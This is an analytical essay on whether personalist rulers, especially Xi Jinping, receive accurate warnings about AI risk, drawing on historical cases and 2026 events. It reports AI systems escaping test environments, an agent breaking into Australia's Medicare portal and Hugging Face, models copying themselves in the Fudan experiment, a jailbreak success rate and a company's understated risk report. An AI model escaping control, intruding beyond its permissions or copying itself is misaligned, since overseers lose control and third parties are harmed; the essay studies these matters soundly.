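Personal rule may lead to worse crisis outcomes by weakening institutions, even given the finding that institutions predict those outcomes better than regime type does. Suppose leaders with poor institutions fail in 60% of their crises and leaders with good ones in 30%, whatever the regime. If 80% of personalist rulers and 30% of other leaders have poor institutions, personalist rulers will fail in 54% of their crises and the others in 39%. Comparing only leaders with similar institutions would show no difference between regimes, even though personal rule had caused the 15-point gap by making poor institutions more common.

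These percentages are invented, and the real gap could be smaller or larger. Personalist rulers have unusual reasons to fear capable officials, because they could die if they lose power. They can also more freely rearrange the institutions that advise them than other leaders can.

The Harris School of Public Policy's *Personalist Penalty* describes a study by Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu of economic growth in 179 countries between 1960 and 2010. Whenever they found that autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the difference was concentrated in personalist regimes. Growth in institutionalized autocracies was statistically indistinguishable from growth in democracies. This shows that the type of autocracy matters for how well a country does, but slow growth may come from theft or fear of confiscation as well as from bad information.

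Secrecy can mislead any leader. Under the Soviet Union's collective leadership, it kept Chernobyl's operators from learning the cause of the Leningrad reactor accident. In a democracy, it limited the number of people who could question Curveball's stories. Democracies' advantage in information is therefore probably smaller for secret weapons than for harvests or unemployment, where outsiders can collect their own figures.

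Personal rule probably does make leaders worse informed on average, but no study cited here measures that effect directly. Much of the effect seems to come from poor institutions, which personalist rulers have strong reasons to choose but other leaders sometimes choose too. Personal rule may make more difference to how long a mistake lasts. The WMD Commission published its account of the Iraq intelligence failure while the president who had ordered the invasion was still in office, whereas in the Soviet Union inspectors could examine Lysenko's farm only after Khrushchev fell.

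## Which AI warnings can reach Xi Jinping

Xi Jinping's colleagues probably could not remove him as Khrushchev's did. Xi has led the Chinese Communist Party since 2012, and no other country has both so dominant a leader and AI laboratories so close to the best in the world. He may soon have to judge a warning about a Chinese model. In August 2026 Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got past the barriers of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

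### How personal Xi's rule is

In 2018 China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. In 2022 Xi took a third term as party leader and filled the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven-man body at the top of the party, with allies. Most observers expect him to seek a fourth term in 2027 (Pak, 2026, *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing*).

The political scientist Susan Shirk described a return to "personalistic rule" in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2018. She argued that the leaders after Mao had made rules, such as retirement ages and a division of labour at the top, to prevent another Mao, and that Xi was dismantling them.

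Other scholars put more weight on the party. Alice Miller argued in *How Strong Is Xi Jinping?* (2014) that his colleagues had given him a mandate for reforms they had already agreed on. Kerry Brown's *Xi* (2022) presents him as a believer whose power comes from the party he serves. Joseph Torigian's 2022 history of the struggles after the deaths of Stalin and Mao suggests that party rules never constrained the leaders very much. If so, the constraints Xi dismantled were weaker than Shirk thinks.

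Miller wrote before the end of term limits, and later events do not fit her view well. Xi's record is mixed on the eight indicators behind the personalism index. He controls top appointments and promotes loyal officers, and military courts have jailed generals after closed trials. But he did not found a new party or create a private army. Like Mao, he has both a strong party and great personal authority.

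In principle the party's Central Committee could check Xi, as the Soviet one checked Khrushchev. The 2022 party congress elected 205 full members and 171 alternates. According to the *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), 162 members and 117 alternates attended in October 2026, a combined drop of about a quarter. Some had died, fallen ill or moved up from alternate to full member, but many had lost their places in purges. A committee that has just seen so many of its members purged is unlikely to overrule Xi. So although he governs through a large and working party, his rule is personalist in the way that matters most for whether bad news reaches him.

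### Routes to Xi

The most visible route is the Politburo study session. Every month or two, an academic or official lectures the party's roughly two dozen senior leaders, who then discuss the subject. On 25 April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University known for his work on computer vision, spoke about strengthening the development and regulation of AI, according to People's Daily Online's list of the sessions. The session was the first on AI since 2018, as CSET notes in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

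On 30 January 2026 Yu Xiaohui, who heads a think tank under the industry ministry, lectured on "future industries", which include nuclear fusion and quantum computing. Trivium China, a research firm, reports in *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026) that about a quarter of the current Politburo's sessions have dealt with technology, up from around 15% between 2018 and 2023.

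Party offices choose the topic and lecturer for each study session and check the text beforehand, so Xi is unlikely to hear an unexpected warning there. When an expert does speak about a danger, officials have usually already decided that the leaders should hear about it.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has a shorter route to Xi than most ministries because it serves as the office of a party commission that he chairs. A warning that passes through fewer offices is less likely to be softened. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, also reports to the top leadership. It looks for enemies, so it will notice a foreign cyberattack sooner than a fault in a Chinese company's training method.

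Xi also receives "internal references", confidential bulletins written by the official news agency, Xinhua, and other state media. The more sensitive the subject, the fewer people receive them. They have often carried news of protests, disasters and corruption that censors kept out of the newspapers. Journalists at Xinhua's head office depend less on a provincial governor than his own staff do, which makes them a partly independent check on him, but they are not independent of Xi.

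State think tanks and universities send policy memos up the same way. A leader may write a comment on a memo, and many institutes count such comments when they judge a researcher's work. This rewards researchers for being relevant, but also for guessing what the leader wants to read. A researcher who thinks Xi wants AI in every factory has more to gain from a memo on how to do that than from a memo on why to wait. The yes-man model describes this incentive fairly well, because nobody can yet check a forecast about a future AI system.

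Senior scientists can sometimes skip these steps. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing who won the Turing Award, his field's highest prize, wrote to Xi in 2024. Xi replied that June with a published letter praising Yao's teaching and research. The letter was about training talent, not the dangers of AI, and it is not publicly known whether Yao has ever raised those dangers with him.

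### What Chinese scientists have said

Yao has warned about those dangers in public. In May 2024 he, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. They warned that companies were trying to build AI systems that act on their own, and that people might permanently lose control of these systems. They thought the worst outcome could include "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

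Two other prominent Tsinghua professors, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, signed the same article. Zhang is a former president of the internet company Baidu. Xue, a public policy specialist, chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, which gives him an official reason to advise the government.

Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that people had given a future superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. That May, he and Zhang had signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

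In March 2024 Yao, Zhang and other Chinese and foreign scientists met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" for AI development. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That December, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two models could already copy themselves. They gave each model control of a computer and told it to make a separate, working copy of itself. A model from the American company Meta succeeded in 50% of trials and one from the Chinese company Alibaba in 90%. The experiment did not show that the models would try to escape without being told to. But unlike the joint statements, it could be repeated by other Chinese laboratories.

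None of these scientists is known to have suffered for such warnings. But Yao, Zhang and Zeng are unusually eminent, and their joint statements call on governments and developers everywhere to act, without asking China to slow down on its own. A junior engineer who thought a particular Chinese model was unsafe would have much less protection, and the warning would be more awkward to deliver.

### What Xi and his officials have said

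Official documents now describe loss of control over AI in direct terms. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, a September 2024 safety framework prepared under the cyberspace regulator's guidance included the possibility that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence might come first. An expert commentary on the regulator's website then said that preventing loss of control meant guarding against threats to human survival.

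A later version of the framework also covers the risk that AI progress might speed itself up, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Many American researchers have a similar fear, that AI systems will design better AI systems faster than people can check the work.

Xi's own statements have moved in the same direction, though more slowly. At the April 2025 study session, he spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for early warning and emergency response systems, according to China Daily's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). The newsletter AI Safety in China saw the session as a strong signal of the leadership's interest in AI development and safety, but noted that its main themes were not new.

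On 17 July 2026 Xi spoke in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. In a section on risk in his *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he said that AI must always remain under human control. Near the end, he said that the faster the technology advanced, the sooner governments had to improve their measures against loss of control (*shikong*).

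Specialists disagree about what he meant. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI, though he had used similar language about new technologies in general at the January study session. But "control" in Chinese policy can also mean censorship, protection against hackers or the use of Chinese-made components. She doubts that the leadership is worried about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. But she says Xi's distinction between risks inherent in AI and secondary ones may be evidence of such worry, since a model that behaves unpredictably would be an inherent risk.

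Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, notes in the same collection that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks. When Chinese models were well behind, officials could treat the dangers of the most capable systems as a distant problem. Lu thinks they now have more reason to take an interest in safety, partly because a country that wants to lead on AI has to show foreign buyers and governments that it shares their concerns. That motive would produce the same speech whether or not Xi was privately worried.

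### The Wuhan doctors

In late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan noticed patients with an unfamiliar pneumonia. On 30 December, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, told former classmates in an online chat that it looked like SARS, the disease that had killed hundreds of people in China in 2003. Police summoned him on 3 January 2020 and made him sign a statement saying he had spread falsehoods. State television had already announced that police had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours. Li had passed on a photograph of a laboratory report taken by Ai Fen, an emergency doctor, and her hospital severely reprimanded her.

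After SARS, China built a reporting system so that hospitals could alert Beijing directly, without waiting for local politicians. In Wuhan, health officials told hospitals to report through them instead. They also used narrow criteria that at first excluded almost everyone without a link to one seafood market. They announced no new cases for much of early January, while the city and province held their annual political meetings.

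National health officials nevertheless learned of the outbreak within days, partly from notices leaked online, and sent experts to Wuhan on 31 December. Xi later said he had given instructions about the outbreak on 7 January. But local officials had obscured how easily the disease passed between people. On 13 January Thailand reported a case in a traveller from Wuhan, which made the danger much harder to dismiss.

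The next day the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS, according to documents obtained by the Associated Press. The government did not tell the public that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January, and it locked down Wuhan three days later. Fear among local officials explains much of the first two weeks of delay, but not the last six days, when Beijing had already alerted its own officials but not the public.

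Lai and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2020 that acting one week earlier would have cut cases in China by 66%, and three weeks earlier by 95%. These are upper limits on what better reporting could have achieved, because they hold only if the government would have taken the same measures with much weaker evidence. Li died of the disease that February, and public anger followed. A central investigation then found that the police had acted improperly, and the police withdrew the reprimand.

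### Economists and generals

Economists have got into trouble for contradicting the official view of growth. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2024 that the authorities had detained Zhu Hengpeng, a deputy director of the Institute of Economics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, after he criticised Xi's management of the economy in a private chat group. Zhu also lost his post.

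Gao Shanwen, the chief economist of a state-owned securities firm, told a Washington audience in December 2024 that growth over the previous two or three years might have averaged about 2%, while the official figure was close to 5%. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that the remarks had angered Xi, who ordered an investigation, and that the authorities had barred Gao from speaking in public.

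Neither case shows that an economist who put the same estimate in a confidential memo would be punished for it. Gao had embarrassed the government in front of foreigners, and Zhu may have offended more by what he said about Xi than by his economics. But Zhu made his remarks in a private chat, and an economist who hears that a colleague was detained over one might reasonably worry that his memo won't stay confidential.

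The purge of the armed forces has gone much further. In 2023 Xi replaced the leaders of the Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear missiles, and that October he removed his defence minister. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission. The other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, came under investigation in January 2026, along with the chief of the joint staff. Of the commission's seven original members, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career political and disciplinary officer, remained.

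Zhang Youxia had known Xi for decades and was one of the few senior officers who had fought in a war. Drew Thompson, a former Pentagon official who had met Zhang, thought he was the officer best placed to tell Xi frankly what the army could do and what losses an invasion of Taiwan would bring. Thompson worried that a successor would be less willing to do so. A replacement who has seen even an old family friend of Xi's removed will probably be more careful, whatever the true reason.

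Investigators can also bring a ruler bad news. *Bloomberg* reported in January 2024 that, according to American intelligence, corruption in the Rocket Force had left some missiles filled with water instead of fuel and some silos with lids that did not open properly. If that was true, Xi seems to have learned something about his missiles that their commanders had hidden from him. At a Politburo study session on 30 July 2026, he asked for closer supervision of big military projects, testing under realistic combat conditions, and firmer loyalty to the party, according to Xinhua. Such inspections are good at finding a missile without fuel but less useful for judging whether an invasion would succeed, because an honest officer's pessimism may look like disloyalty.

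### Control as a party priority

One reason to think Xi might listen to a warning about AI is that a system that escaped human control would also escape the party's control. Puel's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), an essay on the party's fears about AI, describes China's race to develop the technology as inseparable from the need to preserve the party's rule. A scientist who warns Xi that a powerful system might stop obeying orders is therefore describing a danger he already fears. Vavilov lacked this advantage when he defended genetics under Stalin, who thought it false.

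Concern about losing control of AI has also spread from scientists' statements to regulators' documents and then to Xi's speeches over about three years. This is what one would expect if the scientists had caused the change, but it doesn't prove that they did. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator and other agencies turned some of this concern into guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers must improve their ability to detect and stop improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

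The treatment of messengers also supports this view. Zhu and Gao fell out of favour for criticising the economy, while Yao and Zeng discussed human extinction and kept their posts. The leadership evidently does not regard AI risk as a forbidden subject, as genetics was in the Soviet Union after 1948.

### Warnings that would cost something

Sceptics can accept nearly all of this and still doubt that an unwelcome warning would reach Xi. The warnings that have reached the top leadership ask for things such as monitoring, controllable technology and stronger regulators, which Xi and the party would have wanted even if AI posed no special danger.

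In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the risks of AI. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports his concern that hostile uses of AI could endanger the country's political system and ideology. Chen singled out American models as a threat to essential infrastructure. A security minister has good reason to describe a new technology as a foreign weapon, because that makes his ministry more important. His essay is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous he thinks Chinese models are.

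Beijing rejected American calls to slow AI development, as Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Thorbecke writes that Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls as an attempt to hold China back. Lu notes that China still places only modest requirements on the large general-purpose models that other products run on. If Xi were strongly concerned about loss of control, one might expect these models to face the toughest rules.

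The refusal to slow down is weaker evidence than it looks that Xi is misinformed, however, because a well-informed leader who distrusts his rival might make the same choice. Xi may believe that the danger is real and still think it worse to let the United States get there first. Khrushchev likewise knew that Sakharov was loyal and tested the bomb anyway. American leaders face the same temptation, and analysts told CBS News that the race between the two countries could drive humanity "off a cliff" (*U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*).

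A better test would be a warning that did not come from a rival and that Xi could heed only by giving up something he valued. Suppose scientists at a state laboratory reported that China's best new model hid its actions from its testers, and recommended a six-month delay. Accepting the advice would be a sacrifice for Xi, who has staked much of China's economic growth on AI. There is no public record of such a report reaching him. Media reports in mid-2026 suggested that China would restrict the release of its open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This could be an example of such a sacrifice for safety, but Arcesati could not tell whether the motive was safety or fear of losing technology to foreigners.

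A general warning that AI might escape human control has reached Xi, since he has repeated it in public. It is much more doubtful that a specific warning, hard to act on without sacrifice, could reach him, because people who contradicted him on growth, or might have contradicted him on war, have not fared well.

### Evidence from abroad

Xi depends less on his subordinates for news of AI than Mao did for news of the harvest. Foreign companies, government institutes and universities publish a great deal about AI systems that deceive their testers or break out of test environments, and a Chinese official can pass this on without admitting a failure of his own. Chinese models have even helped with the response to some incidents. When OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, the site used a model from the Chinese company Z.AI to analyse the intrusion.

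Xi can easily discount a foreign warning, as Stalin discounted Churchill's. Suppose Xi puts the chance that a future system will escape control at 20%. He thinks American companies would issue dire warnings 90% of the time if the danger were real, and 80% of the time even if it were not, to slow China down. Hearing their warnings should raise his estimate only to 22%. Suppose instead that a Chinese laboratory he trusts reports a dangerous result of its own, and that such a report is seven times as likely if the danger is real. His estimate should rise to 64%.

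These figures are invented, but they show why Chinese scientists matter even when the research is public. Those scientists can repeat a foreign experiment on a Chinese model, as the Fudan team did with self-copying, and so remove the suspicion that the result is an American trick. The Thai case in January 2020 was persuasive for a similar reason, because Thailand had nothing to gain by inventing a sick traveller.

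Talks between governments could provide another channel. DW reported in July 2026 that China and the United States were preparing their first official talks on AI since Donald Trump returned to office. American negotiators could show evidence to Xi's officials, though those officials would still decide how to describe it to him.

Outsiders do not know who briefs Xi on AI in private, how often, or whether those people disagree with each other in front of him. Internal reference reports on AI are secret. Readouts of study sessions record Xi's instructions at length but include only about a sentence on the lecture. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Zheng Nanning mentioned loss of control at the April 2025 session or, if he did, what Xi asked him.

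## Why AI laboratories overstate progress and understate risk

A lecturer can warn Xi about a dangerous model only if someone who works on models has found the danger and reported it. That person's laboratory usually depends on a patron, such as a ministry, a city government or a group of investors, who wants success and cannot judge the work without help.

### Promises and hazards

Patrons can receive inflated promises even if nobody lies. Suppose ten teams honestly estimate how long they need to build an advanced chip. Each actually needs ten years, and their estimates scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of three years. A patron who funds the team with the shortest estimate will, on average, be promised the chip in a little over five years. The other nine teams then learn that they need to promise shorter timelines to win funding.

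Once a project has funding and a ruler's public praise, the officials who chose it will look foolish if it fails, so they have reason to protect it. A scientist who calls it dangerous is asking them to accept a delay now to prevent a harm that may never happen. If the project competes with a foreign rival's, the scientist may also look disloyal.

A laboratory can avoid having bad news to report by not testing for it. Suppose one company runs 100 tests for dangerous behaviour and reports five failures, while its competitor runs none and truthfully says it knows of no problem. A patron who doesn't understand the tests may conclude that the first company's model is the dangerous one. That company's managers then have a reason to run fewer tests next year.

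### The Hanxin chip

In February 2003 Shanghai's government held a press conference to launch Hanxin 1, supposedly the first advanced digital signal processor of wholly Chinese design. Phones and cameras use such chips to process sound and images. The designer, Chen Jin, had returned from the United States in 2000 and worked at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

Chen had tested chips at Motorola but never designed them, according to Cao Cong's essay on scientific corruption in China, *從「漢芯事件」看中國的科學腐敗* (2008). He invented a career as a designer to get his university post. In 2002 he obtained ten Motorola chips through his brother in the United States, had migrant workers sand off the maker's name, and paid a packaging firm to print "Hanxin" in its place.

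A panel of senior scientists certified the chip as a milestone that met advanced international standards. Chen then won more than forty state research projects worth over 100 million yuan, about $12 million. Premier Wen Jiabao visited his laboratory, as The New York Times' *In a Scientist's Fall, China Feels Robbed of Glory* reports.

Cao points out that anyone could have caught Chen by testing the chip and comparing it with the specifications of products already on sale. Chen had built a music player to demonstrate the relabelled chips, but IT World Canada's *Chinese researcher fakes chip* reports that investigators later found Hanxin 1 could not play MP3 files. Some of the experts may have been accomplices, since Cao writes that Chen arranged false certificates from well-known specialists. Others probably preferred not to know. The Christian Science Monitor's *Research fraud rampant in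 China* describes reviewers unwilling to challenge proposals with titles like "national research".

Insiders reported the fraud to more than forty central and local government bodies, which ignored them. A letter in December 2005 prompted two ministries and the Shanghai government to investigate, according to The Register's *Chinese academic fired for 'faking' chip designs* (2006). On 17 January 2006 a detailed account appeared online. The university called it a fabrication and threatened legal action, but dismissed Chen that May, more than three years after the launch.

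The people who exposed Chen had their own motives. The New York Times describes them as colleagues in a dispute with him, while the Monitor describes an assistant who feared being implicated. Their information was still correct, and a patron who ignores accusers because they have a grudge will miss many true accusations.

Iraq's arms officials faked weapons projects at least partly out of fear of Saddam, whereas Chen seems to have wanted money and honours. Cao suggests that Chen may have hoped to use the money to hire good engineers and eventually build a real chip. China also had a collective leadership at the time, so the fraud cannot be blamed on personalist rule. Democratic South Korea had a similar scandal in the same months, when the celebrated biologist Hwang Woo-suk turned out to have faked his stem-cell results. Cao compares what happened afterwards. Hwang's university published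 its findings eleven days after it began investigating, and prosecutors charged him, whereas Chinese prosecutors had still not charged Chen two years after his dismissal.

### The Wuhan chip plant

A district government in Wuhan was the victim of a much more expensive failure. In November 2017 it founded Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing with a Beijing company registered by Cao Shan, who promised to invest 1.8 billion yuan, according to KrASIA's *Out of bargaining chips*. The planned $18.5 billion plant was meant to compete with the world's best chipmakers.

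The founders of the Wuhan chip project had no background in semiconductors, and some had no college degree. ChinaTalk's *Billion Dollar Heist* describes how they still won the support of the Wuhan government, several partner companies and Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Chiang became chief executive, and his reputation probably reassured the other backers. The district government was a poor judge of the project because it had helped found it.

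Hongxin acquired a lithography machine, which prints circuits on silicon, from the Dutch company ASML and mortgaged it, still unused, in January 2020. In July, Wuhan officials were still boasting that it was the only machine in mainland China that could make chips as advanced as 7 nanometres, a claim that the Chinese business magazine Caixin (2020) found misleading.

The national semiconductor programmes were one check that did work. *How China's would-be silicon savior became a debt-ridden disappointment* (Ding, 2020) reports that the company failed to get money from them. Provincial officials dropped the plant from their list of key projects in May 2020, only a month after Wuhan had put it at the top of its own list. According to Asia Financial, an article about the plant's troubles attracted little notice until 30 July, when the district admitted to a large funding gap in its own economic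 report and warned that work could stop at any time.

By then the company could not pay its contractors. Chiang resigned and went home to California, saying "I got caught by surprise" (Patterson, 2020, *China TSMC Rival HSMC Runs Out of Cash, Ex-CEO Says*). The district took over the company, which closed in June 2021 without producing a chip commercially, according to Fortune (2024).

A prestigious technology project can fail in public under Xi, as Hongxin did. A local government admitted the trouble, and Chinese journalists investigated it. But Hongxin had run out of cash, which was hard for its contractors to miss. The danger of an AI model can be harder to notice, because a dangerous model can keep making money and a test that finds nothing wrong does not prove that the model is safe.

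### Robots and treason trials in Russia

Sber, Russia's leading AI company, is a bank in which the state owns just over half the shares. It helped draft the 2019 national AI strategy, and Putin usually speaks about AI at its annual conference. One of his main advisers on AI is therefore the company that gains most from optimism about Russian AI.

Public displays have given Putin and other Russians little reliable information. In December 2018 state television praised a dancing robot named Boris at a youth technology forum. Viewers noticed that it had no visible sensors and worked out that Boris was a man in a costume. In November 2025 a private company introduced AIdol, which it called Russia's first humanoid robot with AI. The robot walked on stage in Moscow, waved and fell on its face. Later that month a Sber robot danced for Putin without mishap.

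There is no sign that Sber faked its robot, but a rehearsed dance shows little about whether a robot can work in an unfamiliar room. AIdol's fall was more informative because it was unplanned.

Russian weapons scientists have a much more serious reason to be careful about what they say. In 2018 Putin boasted of new hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre. In 2022 and 2023 the FSB arrested three specialists in high-speed flight from one institute in Novosibirsk: Anatoly Maslov, Alexander Shiplyuk and Valery Zvegintsev. Courts sentenced Maslov to 14 years for treason and Shiplyuk, the institute's director, to 15. Shiplyuk said the information he was accused of passing on at a conference in China was freely available online.

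The trials were closed, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the men gave away a secret. In an open letter in May 2023, their colleagues wrote that the institute had checked the men's papers and talks for restricted information before approving them. The colleagues said they no longer knew how to do their jobs if an approved talk could lead to prison, and that young researchers were leaving science.

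None of the three men is known to have been punished for criticising a missile. But scientists find many of their mistakes by presenting their work to outsiders, including foreigners, who have no stake in it. A Russian engineer who suspects that a favoured system is unsafe now has good reason to tell as few people as possible.

### What AI companies publish

Many Chinese AI laboratories are private, unlike Soviet design institutes. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund and did not have to promise a ministry anything to get started. Several of the best laboratories also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so outsiders can download the models and test them.

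Chinese AI companies have published less about the dangers of AI than the leading American ones. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their safety practices and disclosures.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 |
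| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 |

The gap between the three leaders and everyone else in December was much wider than the gap between Z.ai and Meta, so a company's country explains only part of the difference. In July the institute found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for capabilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. It also cautioned that its grades reward voluntary disclosure, which is less customary in China, where companies are subject to binding AI regulations instead.

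Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, found in its 2025 survey that Chinese safety research was growing quickly but that few leading developers published results on dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek is one exception. It included safety tests in the peer-reviewed account of its R1 model that *Nature* published in September 2025, and acknowledged that users could bypass the safeguards of openly released models.

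Outsiders have filled some of the gap. In July 2025, the state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and American models for risks including deception and self-copying, and concluded that none had crossed its red lines. Concordia published tests of 50 models from 15 companies that November. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran DeepSeek's models on its own servers. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

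The American centre is part of the Commerce Department, which wants customers to buy American AI, but Chinese laboratories can check its results by repeating its test on the public weights. However, outsiders cannot use those weights to learn about unreleased models or accidents inside the company.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Much the same gap exists in the United States, where outsiders usually know only what a company tells them about its unreleased models. Anthropic discloses a good deal, some of it embarrassing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that its filters against help with biological weapons had failed to cover 133 million contractor chats over eleven months.

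The same report discussed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a process that many American researchers fear could outrun human checks. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. The public version described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". As *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes, the private version added that the company might plausibly have exceeded that figure.

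METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, read both versions and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Because this is below 2, the public wording was literally correct on that measure, but a reader would probably not have guessed how close the figure was. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

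Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress attracts investors, so a simple desire for publicity does not explain the low figure. The company may have wanted to avoid a figure of 2, which would have meant announcing that it had reached a warning threshold it had set itself. Or it may just have been cautious, since in its private report it judged its central estimate more likely to be too high than too low. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended filing with the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

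Most of METR's team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Readers cannot check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that the details "could accelerate other AI developers".

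METR lives on donations and takes no payment for such work, but it depends on companies for access, and they give it free use of their models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a smaller October review, although it removed nothing. METR (2026) still criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

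### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public product. It read non-public files, though OpenAI later found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, in an email to an inbox for tips from the public. Government staff opened the email the next day and confirmed the fault on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

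Australians learned of the breach on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The breach may also have affected three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

For about the first eight weeks of the delay, OpenAI had not recorded what its agent had done, which suggests poor monitoring more than concealment. The next four weeks are harder to excuse because the security team knew by then. The email also moved slowly in Canberra, though nobody there seems to have feared punishment for passing it on.

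No independent check discovered the breach. Australia's security staff had missed it, and the public would probably never have heard of it if OpenAI had kept quiet. Outside scrutiny did expose the delay, after a senator asked for the government's correspondence and a minister released almost 100 pages of it in November.

### Outside checks in China and Russia

China has some equivalents. Since November 2025, companies there have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours, so a Chinese regulator might hear of a breach like the Australian one much sooner than the Australian government did. It is unclear whether companies would treat an agent's intrusion into a foreign website as a reportable incident. Regulators can also demand internal records, whereas METR has to be invited. A confidential report to a regulator could be more useful to a ruler who wants the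 truth than a redacted public one.

But the regulator's officials answer to the same leadership that wants Chinese AI to succeed, and outsiders cannot see whether they soften what they pass on. No outside group is publicly known to have examined a Chinese company's unreleased models and then published findings that contradicted the company. Government bodies ignored confidential complaints about the Hanxin fraud, and it came out when an insider published the details online. Reporters could publish similar details about an AI company today, as Caixin did about Hongxin, if censors let the story stand.

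Russia has fewer checks on AI laboratories' claims. Sber has published the weights of some of its models, so foreigners can test claims about their abilities, and Russian viewers can still ridicule a failed robot demonstration. But no outside evaluator is publicly known to have had METR's kind of access to Sber. An engineer there who wanted to publish evidence of a hidden danger would also have to consider that the FSB might call it treason, which has carried a maximum sentence of life imprisonment since April 2023.

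## AI systems as advisers to rulers

A ruler might use an AI model to check what his officials tell him, because the model can't be jailed for what it reports. An engineer at the Russian bank Sber, by contrast, would risk prison for publishing evidence of a hidden danger. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI could turn the dictator's wish to gather all information in one place from a handicap into an advantage. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) replies that the officials who supply the information would still have reason to falsify it.

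### Estimating a harvest by satellite

Many of the lies that misled earlier rulers concerned things machines can measure. Sensors in Saddam's seventy freshly painted but broken vehicles would have shown that no engine had started. Satellites can photograph a front line, and payment records can show whether a factory that reports record output has bought any steel. An AI model, which has no career to protect, can compare millions of such records with officials' reports.

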